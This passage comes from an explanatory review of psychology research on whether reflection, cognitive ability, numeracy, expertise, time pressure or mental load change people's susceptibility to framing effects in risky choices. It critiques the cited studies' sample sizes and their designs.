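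The design can't explain why these results conflict, so the explanation must be the amount of evidence. LeBoeuf and Shafir tested more people on more problems. They also point out that Smith and Levin's reflective participants still leaned toward the answer the frame favored, though not significantly. A significant effect in one group and a nonsignificant one in another don't by themselves show that the groups differ, because with modest samples the same underlying effect will often be significant in one group and not in the other.

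In *Decision framing*, Simon, Fagley and Halleran (2004) also showed each person one frame, and their results are harder to dismiss. In their first study, with 206 participants, the framing effect disappeared only among people high in both need for cognition and mathematical skill. Asking for a reason made no difference. In the second, with 257 participants, they asked some people to write out the options as they would describe them to a friend. The effect disappeared among those who did this and were also high in need for cognition.

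Both results rest on small subgroups. If each split was near the middle, the subgroup that showed no framing effect in the first study had around 50 people, or 25 per frame. In a group that size, a true effect of 30 points would fail to reach significance nearly half the time. Simon and colleagues did find that the effect varied with the combination of traits, which is better evidence than its absence from one subgroup. But neither study found that need for cognition alone protected people from framing. The writing task also involves more than extra thought. Someone retelling "200 people will be saved" to a friend may well add that the other 400 will die, and so consider both frames.

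The other main source of the belief is a 1998 study with a different design, in which Keith Stanovich and Richard West reported that people who avoided framing effects had greater cognitive ability than people who showed them. As LeBoeuf and Shafir observe, these participants had seen both frames, and Stanovich and West did not report whether ability also predicted resistance to the first frame they saw. Like the result of Study 2, the finding was about consistency between frames.

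Ten years later, in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, Stanovich and West (2008) reported seven studies in which many classic biases, including framing, were uncorrelated with cognitive ability. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, an article from the same research group, specifies that framing effects are largely independent of intelligence in between-subjects designs, where each person sees only one frame. Intelligence is not the same as enjoying thinking, but able people, like reflective ones, do better than others only when they can compare the frames.

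Reflective people may not be more consistent than others even when they see both frames. In 2002, Irwin Levin and colleagues showed the same people both versions of several problems, a week apart, and found that need for cognition was unrelated to consistency. LeBoeuf and Shafir take this to mean that after a week, even people who like to think no longer notice that the versions match. That is plausible, though Lawson and colleagues found that high CRT scorers kept some advantage across sessions at least a day apart. Levin's and Lawson's studies also used different scales and problems, so the length of the gap is only one possible reason their results differ.

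### Several thinking styles at once

Need for cognition might be the wrong trait to measure. In *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making*, Mandel and Kapler (2018) tested it alongside a questionnaire on how comfortable people are with numbers, the CRT, and a scale of actively open-minded thinking, which measures willingness to consider evidence against one's own beliefs. Their participants were 190 Canadian undergraduates in one experiment and 316 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in another. The second experiment added a 1970s questionnaire on "hemispheric dominance." Other researchers have since interpreted high scores on it as a sign of intuitive thinking.

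Each person made one choice about a $600 investment that had gone bad. The sure option was to keep exactly one third of it ($200) in the gain frame and to lose exactly two thirds ($400) in the loss frame. The gamble offered a one-third chance of keeping everything. The frame had some effect despite the word "exactly," as it had in the replication by Simmons and Nelson. Sixty-two percent of the students and 58% of the online workers chose in line with their frame, which corresponds to framing effects of about 24 and 17 points.

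None of the thinking-style measures reliably predicted who made frame-consistent choices once the analysis took the frame into account. With the two samples combined, the correlations were 0.02 for the CRT, −0.05 for comfort with numbers, and 0.08 for both open-minded thinking and need for cognition. Prediction did not improve when Mandel and Kapler counted the tempting wrong answers on the CRT instead of the correct ones, or when they merged the four measures into a single score.

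CRT scores did correlate weakly with frame-consistent choice among the undergraduates. But the students in the gain frame happened to have higher scores, and people in that frame were more likely to choose as predicted whatever their score. After adjusting for this, the correlation was 0.11, which was not significant. Mandel and Kapler describe the original relationship as going in the predicted direction, but they coded frame-consistent choices as the higher value, so a positive correlation means that high scorers followed the frame slightly more.

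Other results for the CRT are also mixed. Mandel and Kapler cite two studies that found a link with framing and two that found none. In 2025 Reyna and colleagues found that students with higher CRT scores showed more framing. An older experiment, cited by LeBoeuf and Shafir, also suggests that thinking may amplify a frame. Messages stressing losses were more effective than messages stressing gains at encouraging people to check for disease, but only among those high in need for cognition.

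*Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (2026) helps explain how a test that predicts good decisions can fail to predict resistance to framing. In this University of Cologne study, 249 people each made 250 judgments from uncertain clues and 16 risky choices. None of the tasks contained a misleading cue, and the experiment did not vary frames. People with high CRT scores chose more rationally, but the same model of how people combine information best explained the choices of both high and low scorers. The high scorers seemed to use the same process more efficiently and consistently. If that carries over to framing problems, reflective people would interpret the wording of the options as anyone else does, then choose more reliably based on that interpretation. They would be more consistent than others when shown both frames, but just as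 susceptible to framing when shown only one.

### Weak measures or small samples

The studies might have missed an effect because their questionnaires measured thinking poorly or their samples were too small. LeBoeuf and Shafir's Study 2 addresses the concern about questionnaires. The same scale that failed to predict first answers did predict consistency, which it could not have done if it had recorded only noise.

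The data from Study 1 also allow a rough check of whether the sample was large enough. If the reflective half of the students had shown half the framing effect of the rest (17 points against 35, which keeps the average at 26), their personal framing scores would have averaged about 0.59 and the others' about 0.67. Judging from the reported significance test, individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.22, so need for cognition and framing would have correlated at around −0.2. With 365 students, the observed correlation of 0.02 is compatible with true values from about −0.08 to 0.12. Study 1 was therefore large enough to detect a halving of the effect, but it could have missed a difference of six or seven points between the two halves.

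Mandel and Kapler's combined sample of 506 was larger, but each person made only one choice, which measures a person's susceptibility to framing less precisely than several do. If the reflective half had been completely immune to framing, the correlation would again have been about −0.2, and the data rule this out for all four scales. If framing had been half as strong among them, the expected correlation would have been about −0.07, which for the CRT is at the edge of the range consistent with the data. Mandel and Kapler write that the results are "clearly" not due to a lack of statistical power. They are right that the study could have detected complete immunity, but they are overconfident about weaker effects. Their own reading of the literature allows for a weak effect. If the true relationship is very small, some studies will detect it and others won't, so the results will look mixed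 even though they don't conflict.

Measurement error was also too small to hide a large effect. In the two samples, reliability was 0.85 and 0.95 for the need-for-cognition scale, and 0.71 and 0.80 for the CRT. Even at 0.71, random error would shrink a correlation by only about 16%, from −0.20 to −0.17.

A different weakness of the CRT is that it may not measure reflection purely. The Cologne paper lists the common criticisms that scores depend heavily on skill with numbers, that people who have seen the problems before do better, and that people who take longer are only slightly more likely to answer correctly. Prior exposure may have raised some scores in Mandel and Kapler's samples. Their undergraduates averaged 0.69 correct answers out of three, while their online workers, all of whom had completed at least a thousand paid tasks on the site, averaged 2.06. None of these criticisms applies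 to need for cognition, which produced the same null result.

Studying people with more extreme scores is another way to find a hidden effect, since a median split puts many nearly identical people in opposite groups. McElroy, Dickinson and Levin (2020), in *Thinking about decisions*, selected participants who were especially high or low in need for cognition and gave them a wide range of decision tasks. They concluded that more thought improves complex decisions but doesn't influence simple ones. A choice between two programs, each described in a sentence, is presumably closer to the simple kind, where there is little to gain from extra thought.

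The questionnaires don't measure how hard anyone thought about a particular problem. A student who enjoys philosophy may score as a deep thinker on a trait scale and still spend only ten seconds on a made-up epidemic halfway through an hour of other tasks. LeBoeuf and Shafir came closer to changing what people did at the moment of choice by asking them for a rationale. But they asked for the preference and the reason together, so a student could choose first and then write down whatever made the choice look sensible.

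## Experts and people good with numbers

Physicians and intelligence agents regularly make risky decisions, and accountants work with numbers every day, so these professionals should be less affected by framing than students if training or experience protects against it. Tversky and Kahneman's *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* describes an early medical study in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer after reading either survival rates or mortality rates. Overall, 18% chose radiation given survival rates and 44% given mortality rates. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic patients, which suggests that medical training and experience did not protect the physicians from framing.

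Judges show framing effects too, but Reyna and colleagues point out that judges aren't necessarily good with numbers. The team therefore tested accountants, who are.

### Accountants

The study compared 259 certified public accountants, who had practiced for 11 years on average, with 648 college students. Everyone answered one problem about lives and one about money, one framed as a gain and the other as a loss. In the money problem, a company faces a $300,000 fine for outdated pollution controls. The gain version offers a choice between saving $100,000 of the fine for certain and a one-third chance of saving all of it. In the loss version, the company either pays $200,000 for certain or takes a two-thirds chance of paying the full $300,000. The instructions stressed that every number was exact, which should have kept people from reading "$100,000" as "at least $100,000."

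The students chose the risky option 29.6% of the time in the gain frame and 64.5% in the loss frame, a framing effect of 34.9 points. The accountants chose it 42.4% and 78.3% of the time, an effect of 35.9 points. They chose the risky option more often than the students in both frames, but the framing effect was almost the same.

Accountants also had no particular advantage when the problem was about money. Framing effects were somewhat smaller in the money problem than in the disease problem, but the reduction was about the same for accountants and students. However, the money problem involved a pollution fine, which is arguably only loosely related to accounting. Four in five of the accountants worked mainly in audit or tax, so gambling on a penalty may have been nearly as unfamiliar to them as to the students.

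The accountants gave matching answers more often than the students, but this may reflect a taste for gambling rather than resistance to the frame. Of the accountants, 49% took the sure option both times or the gamble both times, compared with 42% of the students. Combining these figures with the choice percentages shows that the extra matches came from gambling. About 35% of the accountants gambled on both problems, compared with 18% of the students, while only 14% took the sure option twice, compared with 24%. Among the accountants whose two answers differed, 113 followed the frames and only 20 went against them.

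Reyna and colleagues also gave everyone the CRT. Dual-process theory predicts that framing effects should shrink as scores rise.

| CRT score | Students: risky, gain | Students: risky, loss | Students: FE (points) | Accountants: risky, gain | Accountants: risky, loss | Accountants: FE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.7% | 52.3% | 18.6 | 47.5% | 80.4% | 32.9 |
| 1 | 29.7% | 67.9% | 38.2 | 48.2% | 78.5% | 30.3 |
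| 2 | 30.3% | 65.8% | 35.5 | 24.9% | 81.2% | 56.3 |
| 3 | 24.5% | 68.1% | 43.6 | 49.6% | 74.5% | 24.9 |

Among students, the framing effect instead grew with scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). Most of the increase was between students who got no problems right and those who got one right. Carelessness could explain some of this, because people who answer at random fail the CRT and show no framing effect. But it can't easily explain all of it, because students who scored zero still preferred the sure option by about two to one in the gain frame.

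The accountants' figures are too erratic to show a trend in either direction. Accountants with perfect scores showed the smallest effect and those who missed one problem showed the largest, but each of these groups had fewer than 100 people.

The two samples had nearly identical CRT scores. About a third of each got all three problems right, compared with 17% across 35 earlier studies. Because the groups were about equally reflective by this measure, comparing them is a better test of professional experience. But the students were unusually capable, so the study can't show how accountants compare with people who struggle with numbers.

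### Intelligence agents

Reyna and three colleagues at Cornell University had already reported in 2014 that intelligence agents showed larger framing effects than college students. In *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*, they gave both groups, and adults who had finished college, 30 risky-choice problems in gain and loss frames. The agents were also more confident in their choices than the students. The other adults were at least as biased as the students but less biased than the agents.

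The Association for Psychological Science's *Intelligence Agents May Be Prone to Irrational Decision Making* describes a study of 36 agents, all from one anonymous federal agency. Each agent got 30 problems, so the study could measure an individual's susceptibility to framing fairly well. But 36 people from one agency are a narrow basis for conclusions about the profession, let alone about expertise.

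Nobody assigned these people to their careers at random, either. People who apply to an intelligence agency may already differ from others in age, confidence or attitude to risk, and the agency then selects among them. The middle group helps a little, because Reyna's team chose those adults to resemble the students. Based on that group's results, some of the difference may come with adulthood rather than intelligence work. To separate the effect of the job from the effect of selection, researchers would need to do something like test recruits before they start and again several years later.

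In its one experimental manipulation, the team changed the problems in a way that fuzzy-trace theory predicts should enlarge framing effects, and the students then looked as biased as the agents. The team probably deleted part of the gamble, leaving only the contrast between some and none, since Reyna and colleagues have cited this study for such deletions. The result shows that students can reach the agents' level of bias when a problem is pared down to its gist, though the agents' bias may have had a different cause.

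In a much bigger study that Reyna also led, the accountants did not show larger framing effects than the students. They should have if experience generally enlarged these effects. Together, the two studies are stronger evidence that experience doesn't protect people from framing effects than that it makes people more susceptible to them.

### When skill with numbers helps

Some earlier research had found that numeracy, or skill with numbers, does reduce framing effects. In *Numeracy and decision making*, Peters, Västfjäll and colleagues (2006) asked people to rate the exam performance of five students on a scale from −3 to +3. One version might say that Emily got 74% of her answers correct, and another that she got 26% incorrect. The less numerate participants showed the larger framing effect. This is attribute framing, in which the wording describes a single feature and participants don't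 choose between a sure outcome and a gamble.

In the same research, skill with numbers made another bias worse. Consider a bet with a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9 and no payout otherwise, and a second bet that is the same except that losing costs 5 cents. The first is worth 7/36 × $9 = $1.75 on average and the second about $1.71, yet people rate the second as more attractive. This difference was larger among numerate people. Peters and colleagues argued that numerate people have stronger feelings when they compare numbers, so a $9 prize that seems modest on its own appeals to them more next to a 5-cent loss.

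Zhu and Feldman repeated these experiments using a plan that reviewers approved before data collection. Chambers (2023), in *Assessing the replicability of specific links between numeracy and decision-making*, judged the replication broadly successful. Numerate people again showed weaker attribute framing, but the difference was small, accounting for about 1% of the variation in ratings once other factors were set aside. Sobków, Jurewicz and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Numeracy in Judgment and Decision Making*, found no significant link between numeracy and the size of the framing effect among 209 Polish speakers. This is weak evidence against a link, because a sample that size would detect one as small as Zhu and Feldman's only about 30% of the time.

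In *Health numeracy in Japan*, respondents rated the risk of surgery when given its survival rate and when given its death rate. The more numerate gave similar ratings to both. The less numerate rated the surgery as riskier when they read the survival rate, the opposite of what we would expect if the word "death" alarmed them. Perhaps they reacted to the size of the number, since an operation's survival rate is usually higher than its death rate. If so, the more numerate were consistent more because they understood what the percentage measured than because they stayed calm.

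Risky choices go differently. Fitz, Stecuła and colleagues (2024), in *Objective numeracy exacerbates framing effects from decision-making under political risk*, surveyed 2,813 American adults in May 2023, while Congress was considering a deal to raise the government's debt ceiling. They adapted the disease problem to 6 million jobs. One deal would preserve 2 million for certain (or lose 4 million), and the other offered a one-third chance of preserving them all. After adjusting for education, income, political knowledge and other traits, they estimated these choices:

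| Numeracy | Chose the certain deal, jobs preserved | Chose the risky deal, jobs lost | FE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 63% | 56% | 19 |
| High | 72% | 63% | 35 |

Careless answers from low scorers could account for some of the gap, although Fitz and colleagues had removed 650 people who failed an attention check. In the loss frame, a higher need for cognition, or enjoyment of thinking, went with a weaker inclination to gamble among the less numerate and a stronger one among the numerate. This is hard to reconcile with the small study by Simon, Fagley and Halleran, in which the framing effect disappeared only among people high in both mathematical skill and need for cognition.

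Other results for numeracy vary. *Numeracy and Legal Decision Making* (Rowell and Bregant, 2017) found no significant relationship between law students' math skills and their susceptibility to framing. *Decision paradoxes motivating prospect theory* (2019) reports that the choice patterns that inspired prospect theory become more common as numerical ability rises.

The ability to convert one frame into the other may explain much of this. Someone who reads "74% correct" can convert it to "26% incorrect" and consider both frames. Because there is only one quantity to evaluate, seeing it both ways may well settle the rating. An accountant can make the same conversion in the disease problem, from 200 saved to 400 dead, but that doesn't settle whether to gamble, because the two options have equal expected values.

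Arithmetic is more useful when one option is worth more on average. Reyna and colleagues offered participants a choice between $1 million for certain and a gamble worth $1.39 million on average. Among accountants, 46% of those with a CRT score of zero took the gamble, compared with 65% of those with perfect scores. Both groups were more willing to gamble here than in the gain-frame problems, where the gamble was not worth more than the certain option.

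This reconciles the accountant results with the exam-score results, but it only explains why skill might fail to reduce framing in risky choices, not why numerate people in the debt-ceiling survey showed more of it. Fitz and colleagues suggest that numerate people may be more sensitive to the difference between an impossible outcome and a possible one, which is close to the contrast between some and none in fuzzy-trace theory. They also suggest that numerate people may focus on calculations at the expense of gist. The second idea is less convincing here, because the two deals come out equal when calculated correctly.

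### Philosophers with time to reflect

Experimenters can randomly assign people to reflect, which they can't do with a profession such as accounting. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, did this with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. They told a random half to weigh arguments for and against their first reaction and to consider "different ways of describing the case." They also made this half wait 15 seconds after reading each problem before answering. The others got no special instructions.

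The framing problems were a version of the disease problem with 800 lives at stake and a similar one about a nuclear meltdown. On the first problem they saw, 32% of the philosophers chose the risky program in the gain frame and 79% in the loss frame, an FE of 47 points. For the other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%, an FE of 40 points. The 7-point difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. But if equal numbers saw each frame, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 17 points, so philosophical training is unlikely to have reduced the effect by more than a few points.

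Reflection didn't reduce the framing effect either, although the instructions to reflect raised the median time on the first problem from 45 to 77 seconds. The instructions also came close to a hint to look for the other frame, which anyone could have found by subtraction. Among the philosophers, 62% said they were familiar with framing effects and 13% claimed expertise in them, but neither group was reliably less susceptible.

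The second problem used the other story and the opposite frame. People's answers to it shifted toward the answers given by those who saw the opposite frame first, as if they were still anchored on the first frame. Reyna and colleagues found no such carryover, perhaps because problems about an epidemic and a corporate fine look less alike than problems about an epidemic and a meltdown.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman argue that this shift is evidence against Mandel's theory that people read "at least" into the numbers. People could read the second problem that way as easily as the first, so if he were right, the framing effect should have been just as large in both. They also think experts would know the numbers are meant to be exact.

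The same people judged moral dilemmas about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people. In one, someone can flip a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In another, someone can stop it by pushing a hiker into its path. Comparing these actions isn't a test of framing, because the actions differ. But the order in which participants read about them affected their ratings, and it shouldn't have. They gave the two actions the same moral rating 24% of the time when they read about the switch first and 45% when they read about it second.

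Here reflection changed people's judgments but did not reduce the influence of order. Across this pair and a similar one, in which a trapdoor replaced the push, 39% of those told to reflect rated both actions the same, compared with 54% of the others. An experiment that used only one order would have shown that reflection makes people draw finer moral distinctions, but not that those distinctions still depended on what they had read first.

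These results bear on a dispute about whether philosophers can use their intuitions about imaginary cases as evidence. Defenders of the practice argue that laypeople's biases don't matter if trained philosophers are free of them. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy website Daily Nous, that argument may only have delayed the challenge, because researchers can easily run the same tests on philosophers. The post adds that other studies have since confirmed Schwitzgebel and Cushman's findings.

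Another reply from defenders is to trust only philosophers who had already settled their views. But 40% of the philosophers in this sample claimed a stable opinion on the boxcar dilemmas and the related moral principle, and order affected them no less than the rest. If anything, order seemed to affect specialists in ethics more than other philosophers. Depending on the order, the share who rated both actions the same went from 26% to 56% among the specialists and from 42% to 52% among the others, though the difference between the groups was not quite significant.

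A better reply is that philosophers argue over a case for years, with critics who describe it in other ways, rather than publishing what they think after a minute or two. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found their results surprising, and are still inclined to think that people with enough expertise and stable views wouldn't be swayed much. Their experiment can't rule that out, but it does undermine trust in a philosopher's considered answer to a questionnaire, which is much closer than years of argument to what most people mean by stopping to think.

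### Gist or a closer reading of the words

Experts who show strong framing effects might rely more on gist, as Reyna and colleagues believe. They might also be better at picking up hints from a speaker's choice of words, as experienced people often are in their own fields. The two explanations lead to different predictions about when experts should show larger framing effects than novices.

| Change to the problem | If experts rely more on gist | If experts infer more from the wording |
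|---|---|---|
| Delete the "none" part of the gamble | The experts' extra framing disappears | It can remain, because the speaker still chose "saved" or "die" |
| Leave only the contrast between some and none | It grows | It need not grow |
| Tell participants that a coin toss decided the wording | It stays the same | It disappears |

Deletions alone wouldn't prove the gist account, because the explicated valence account predicts similar results without relying on a contrast between some and none. DeKay (2024) used a design that could help distinguish the two accounts. He described the good side, the bad side or both sides of each option, which gives nine versions of the gain problem and nine of the loss problem. Researchers can look for a framing effect in each of the 81 resulting pairs. His participants were students and members of online panels, not professionals.

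No study of experts crossed profession with both kinds of change. The agents study varied the problems but, as far as its published summary shows, not the source of the wording. The accountants read that the numbers were exact, which guards against the "at least" reading, but they could still treat "saved" as a recommendation. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell varied the speaker's motives and freedom to choose the frame, but didn't compare experts with novices. The test also needs experts who reliably show larger framing effects than novices. Accountants and philosophers don't, so the obvious candidates are intelligence agents. A study would need many more than 36 of them.

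## Time pressure, mental load and decision speed

Experimenters can also try to prevent reflection by giving people a deadline or something else to think about. According to dual-process theory, framing effects come from a fast reaction that slower thought corrects. If so, hurrying or distracting people should enlarge the effects, and extra time should shrink them. These predictions are separate, because rushing people could enlarge framing effects even if giving them extra time didn't shrink them.

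### One second to choose

The best-known evidence for the first prediction comes from Guo, Trueblood and Diederich (2016), in *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision-making*. They gave 195 students at the University of California, Irvine a gambling task with imaginary money. In a typical round, a student received $78 and then chose between a sure amount and a gamble with a 26% chance of keeping all $78 and a 74% chance of losing it all. The sure option read "Keep $20" in the gain frame and "Lose $58" in the loss frame, but it left the student with $20 in both. The gamble looked identical in both frames, and its average value was also about $20 (0.26 × $78).

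Each student made 144 of these choices at their own pace and 144 with a one-second limit. The average choice took 2.1 seconds without the limit and 0.56 seconds with it. At their own pace, students gambled 40% of the time in the gain frame and 59% in the loss frame, a framing effect of 19 points. Under the limit, they gambled 31% and 65% of the time, an effect of 34 points.

Besides the time limit, the two conditions differed in their instructions and feedback. Most students read "Maximize your money" in the unhurried block and "Respond quickly" in the other, and students saw what they had earned after each choice only in the unhurried block. Guo and colleagues made the instructions and feedback more alike in two further experiments in Bremen, where students played for real money. In the third experiment, they also compared a one-second limit with a three-second limit rather than with no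 limit.

Two other teams have since used versions of the task while tracking participants' eye movements. Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson (2021), in *Time to Pay Attention?*, ran a preregistered replication in Toronto. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, tested students in China.

| Experiment | People | Limits compared | FE with more time (points) | FE with less time (points) |
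|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, first | 195 | None and 1 second | 19 | 34 |
| Guo and colleagues, second | 13 | None and 1.25 seconds | 13 | 18 |
| Guo and colleagues, third | 52 | 3 seconds and 1 second | 4 | 14 |
| Roberts and colleagues | 45 | None and 1 second | 12 | 30 |
| Gong and colleagues, first | 26 | None and 1 second | 13 | 74 |

The framing effect grew in all five experiments. In the three by Guo and colleagues, the effect sizes (η²) for the increase were 0.29, 0.31 and 0.31. By this measure, a shift shared across participants accounted for about 30% of the change in their framing effects, and differences between people accounted for the rest. The second experiment had only 13 participants, but each made choices in four sessions on different days, so it measured each person's susceptibility to framing fairly precisely.

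The 74-point effect is much larger than the others, and the published figures behind it are inconsistent. Gong and colleagues report that unhurried students gambled 49% of the time in the loss frame. But they also report rates of 69% when the sure option was on the left and 57% when it was on the right. Because that option appeared equally often on each side, the overall rate should be about 63%, which would raise the unhurried framing effect from 13 points to about 28. The result is in the same direction as those of the other experiments, but its size is not reliable.

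### Longer limits

A longer time limit produced a different result in 1993, when Ola Svenson and Lehman Benson gave people 40 seconds to answer the disease problem and some choices between lotteries. According to Guo and colleagues, this reduced the framing effect, which suggests that the effect takes time to develop. Guo and colleagues think people may have used different strategies with 40 seconds than with one second. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, a review, cautions that people who answer faster than others may still be slow enough to be deliberating. Forty seconds is plenty of time to deliberate on a choice described in a few sentences.

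Roberts and colleagues suggest that the effect of time pressure also depends on the format of the problem. Time pressure has tended to increase framing effects in experiments with pictures and reduce them in experiments with more text, perhaps because people can see a gain or loss in a colored pie chart at a glance but have to read a description before its wording can influence them. Someone hurrying through the disease problem might not take in the frame at all.

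Gosling and Moutier (2017), in *High But Not Low Probability of Gain Elicits a Positive Feeling*, compared 20 students who had a four-second limit with 20 who had none. The limit did not detectably change the framing effect. But the unhurried students in Irvine took only about two seconds per choice in a similar task, so four seconds may not have hurried anyone. With such small groups, the experiment could also have missed a modest change. Gosling and Moutier ran it to check whether the four-second limit in an earlier brain-imaging study had influenced that study's results, and it is better evidence on that question than on time pressure in general.

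The gamble's odds mattered much more than time pressure in their experiment. When the gamble offered a better than even chance of winning, students took it 35% of the time in the gain frame and 71% in the loss frame. When the chance was worse than even, the figures were 47% and 50%. A deadline can't do much to change a framing effect that the odds have already removed, so an experiment's choice of gambles may influence its results on time pressure.

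Wegier and Spaniol (2015), in *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions*, gave each of 40 students a time limit based on how long that student had taken in practice. Under time pressure, students chose the risky option less often when they stood to lose money (32%, down from 38%) and more often when they stood to win money (40%, up from 34%), though the second change could have been due to chance. This is the opposite of the pattern in the Irvine experiment. However, Wegier and Spaniol compared real gains with real losses, such as winning $1 and losing $1, rather than two descriptions of the same outcome, such as keeping $20 of $78 and losing $58 of it. Their result therefore concerns how time pressure changes people's attitudes to winning and losing, which may differ from how it changes their response to wording.

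### What hurried people look at

Dual-process theory predicts larger framing effects under a one-second limit, but Roberts and colleagues propose another cause for them. Looking at information takes time, so people may decide after seeing only part of the display. If the frame influences which part they see, the framing effect will grow even if no emotion is involved.

The eye-tracking data fit this account. Participants made 54.4% of their choices after looking at only one option when hurried, compared with 11.7% when they had no time limit. When they looked at only one option, they nearly always chose it. The frame influenced where they looked first, apparently because sure gains and sure losses were shown as solid light or dark gray pie charts, and people could see the shade in their peripheral vision. In the gain frame, they looked at the gamble first 42% of the time when unhurried and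 32% when hurried. In the loss frame, the figures were 58% and 60%.

Their choices followed the same pattern. Time pressure cut gambling in the gain frame from 52% to 34% but left it at 64% in the loss frame. Roberts and colleagues reanalyzed earlier experiments and found that time pressure had always had less influence in the loss frame than in the gain frame, and sometimes none. This counts against the idea that time pressure triggers an emotional aversion to losses, because such an aversion should be clearest when the options are described as losses.

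A rough calculation shows how much of the increase these glances could explain. Suppose that hurried people who looked at one option always chose it, and that their first looks were split in the same way as everyone else's. The framing effect in their choices would be 60 − 32 = 28 points. Suppose also that the remaining choices had the same 12-point effect as unhurried ones. Then

FE = (0.544 × 28) + (0.456 × 12) ≈ 21 points

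This is about halfway between the unhurried effect of 12 points and the hurried effect of 30. The rest of the increase may have come from what people did after the first look. When hurried participants looked at both options, they tended to choose the one they saw second. Roberts and colleagues suggest that people accepted the first option if it was good enough and otherwise moved on. The first option's value influenced whether they moved on, except when it was a sure loss. Emotion could have played some role in that exception, since people who dislike any certain loss would move on whatever its size.

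The first look might reflect a preference rather than cause it. Someone drawn to a sure gain could look at it first and choose it for the same reason. To separate the two, Gong and colleagues controlled what people saw first in their second experiment. They showed 24 students one option half a second before the other. Under time pressure, the students gambled 54% of the time when the gamble appeared first and 41% when the sure option did. Without time pressure, the order had a small effect in the opposite direction (46% and 50%). So what people see first influences their choices when they are in a hurry.

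In this experiment, time pressure no longer reliably increased the framing effect overall (p = 0.10). We would expect this if time pressure increases the effect mainly by changing where people look first, because here the experimenters chose where people looked first. But with 24 people, the experiment could easily have missed an increase. Gong and colleagues favor an explanation from fuzzy-trace theory, in which hurried people rely more on the gist of the options, though they acknowledge that they didn't test the mechanism directly.

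Their eye-tracking data from the first experiment are harder to use. They report that hurried students looked at the two options for a combined 1.1 seconds per choice but took less than 0.7 seconds on average to respond. The looking times may include something other than the choice. Roberts and colleagues provide better evidence on how little of the display hurried people see.

### Remembering letters or emotional words

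Another way to interfere with deliberation is to impose cognitive load, which means occupying people's working memory, the capacity to keep information in mind while using it. In a 2008 experiment, Whitney, Rinehart and Hinson had people remember a string of letters while making choices like those in the Irvine task. Participants chose faster and gambled less under load, but they showed the usual framing effect with and without it.

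The same laboratory later compared different kinds of load in *Working memory loads differentially influence frame-induced bias and normative choice* (Hinson, Whitney and colleagues, 2019). The researchers divided 80 adults into four groups and analyzed the choices of 76. During each choice, one group had to remember five random letters, a second a pleasant word, a third an unpleasant word, and a fourth nothing. If framing effects come from an emotional reaction that reasoning restrains, the letters should have increased the effects by leaving less capacity for reasoning, and the words might have changed them by altering people's feelings.

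The letters produced a large, steady effect, about 10 points bigger than in the group with no load. The emotional words did not reliably increase it. Among people remembering pleasant words, the effect appeared only in the second half of the session. Among those remembering unpleasant words, it appeared in the first half but was not reliable in the second. Hinson and colleagues could not fully explain this. Getting used to the words might explain why the effect declined in the unpleasant-word group, but not why it appeared late in the pleasant-word group. Each group had only about 19 people, so either pattern may be due to chance.

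This doesn't show that emotion is irrelevant. People recalled the single words correctly at least 98% of the time, compared with 78% for the letters, so the groups differed in how hard they had to work as well as in the emotional content of what they remembered. Hinson and colleagues also didn't measure whether the words made anyone feel anything.

After each choice, they also asked a factual question about the options, such as whether the sure amount had been $5. People remembering letters answered fewer correctly. In all four groups, the framing effect was large on trials where people answered wrong and small where they answered right. This resembles the eye-tracking result, since people who don't take in the amounts have little besides the frame to base their choice on.

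However, the gain and loss problems in this experiment were different choices, not one choice worded two ways. One offered a sure gain of $5 and the other a sure loss of $5, and the gambles differed too, so a person paying close attention would have had good reason to answer them differently. Load may have changed the gap between the two kinds of problem by affecting how well people weighed the amounts, even if it had no effect on their response to wording. The experiment is useful evidence on how load affects risky choice in general, but weaker evidence on framing effects as Tversky and Kahneman defined them.

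### Brain scans and fast answers

A 2006 study by Benedetto De Martino and three colleagues was one of the imaging studies that linked frame-consistent choices to the amygdala. The task used in Irvine was modeled on theirs. They also found that people who were less susceptible to framing had more activity in the orbital and medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. But activity in a brain region doesn't show that the region causes the choice. *Neural evidence for description dependent reward processing in the framing effect* cites a study in which patients with amygdala damage showed normal framing effects.

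Rosa Li and colleagues proposed the rival interpretation, that framing effects reflect low mental effort, in 2017, and Hinson and colleagues use it to explain their own results. Part of Li's evidence was that people took longer when they chose against the frame. This fits the idea that resisting a frame takes effort, but response times can be misleading.

Many psychologists model a choice as a gradual build-up of evidence that ends when one option is far enough ahead. Suppose a woman chooses as soon as one option leads by 60 points. Her liking for certainty gives the sure option 50 points a second. The gain frame adds another 30 points a second, and the loss frame subtracts 30.

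- Gain frame: the sure option gains 50 + 30 = 80 points a second, so she chooses it after 60/80 = 0.75 seconds.
- Loss frame: the sure option gains 50 − 30 = 20 points a second, so she chooses it after 60/20 = 3 seconds.

A person might quickly choose the option favored by a gain frame, then take longer to choose against a loss frame. Even if she weighs the options in the same way both times, the second choice can take longer because the considerations are more evenly balanced. The difference in speed therefore doesn't show that she followed her intuition the first time and overruled it the second.

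Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, found this problem in real data. Once they accounted for how strongly people preferred one option, neither type of choice was systematically faster. In their commentary, *Rethinking fast and slow*, Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) note that the examples came from economic games and choices between rewards at different times, so they didn't test framing directly. The same reasoning applies wherever researchers treat quick answers as intuitive.

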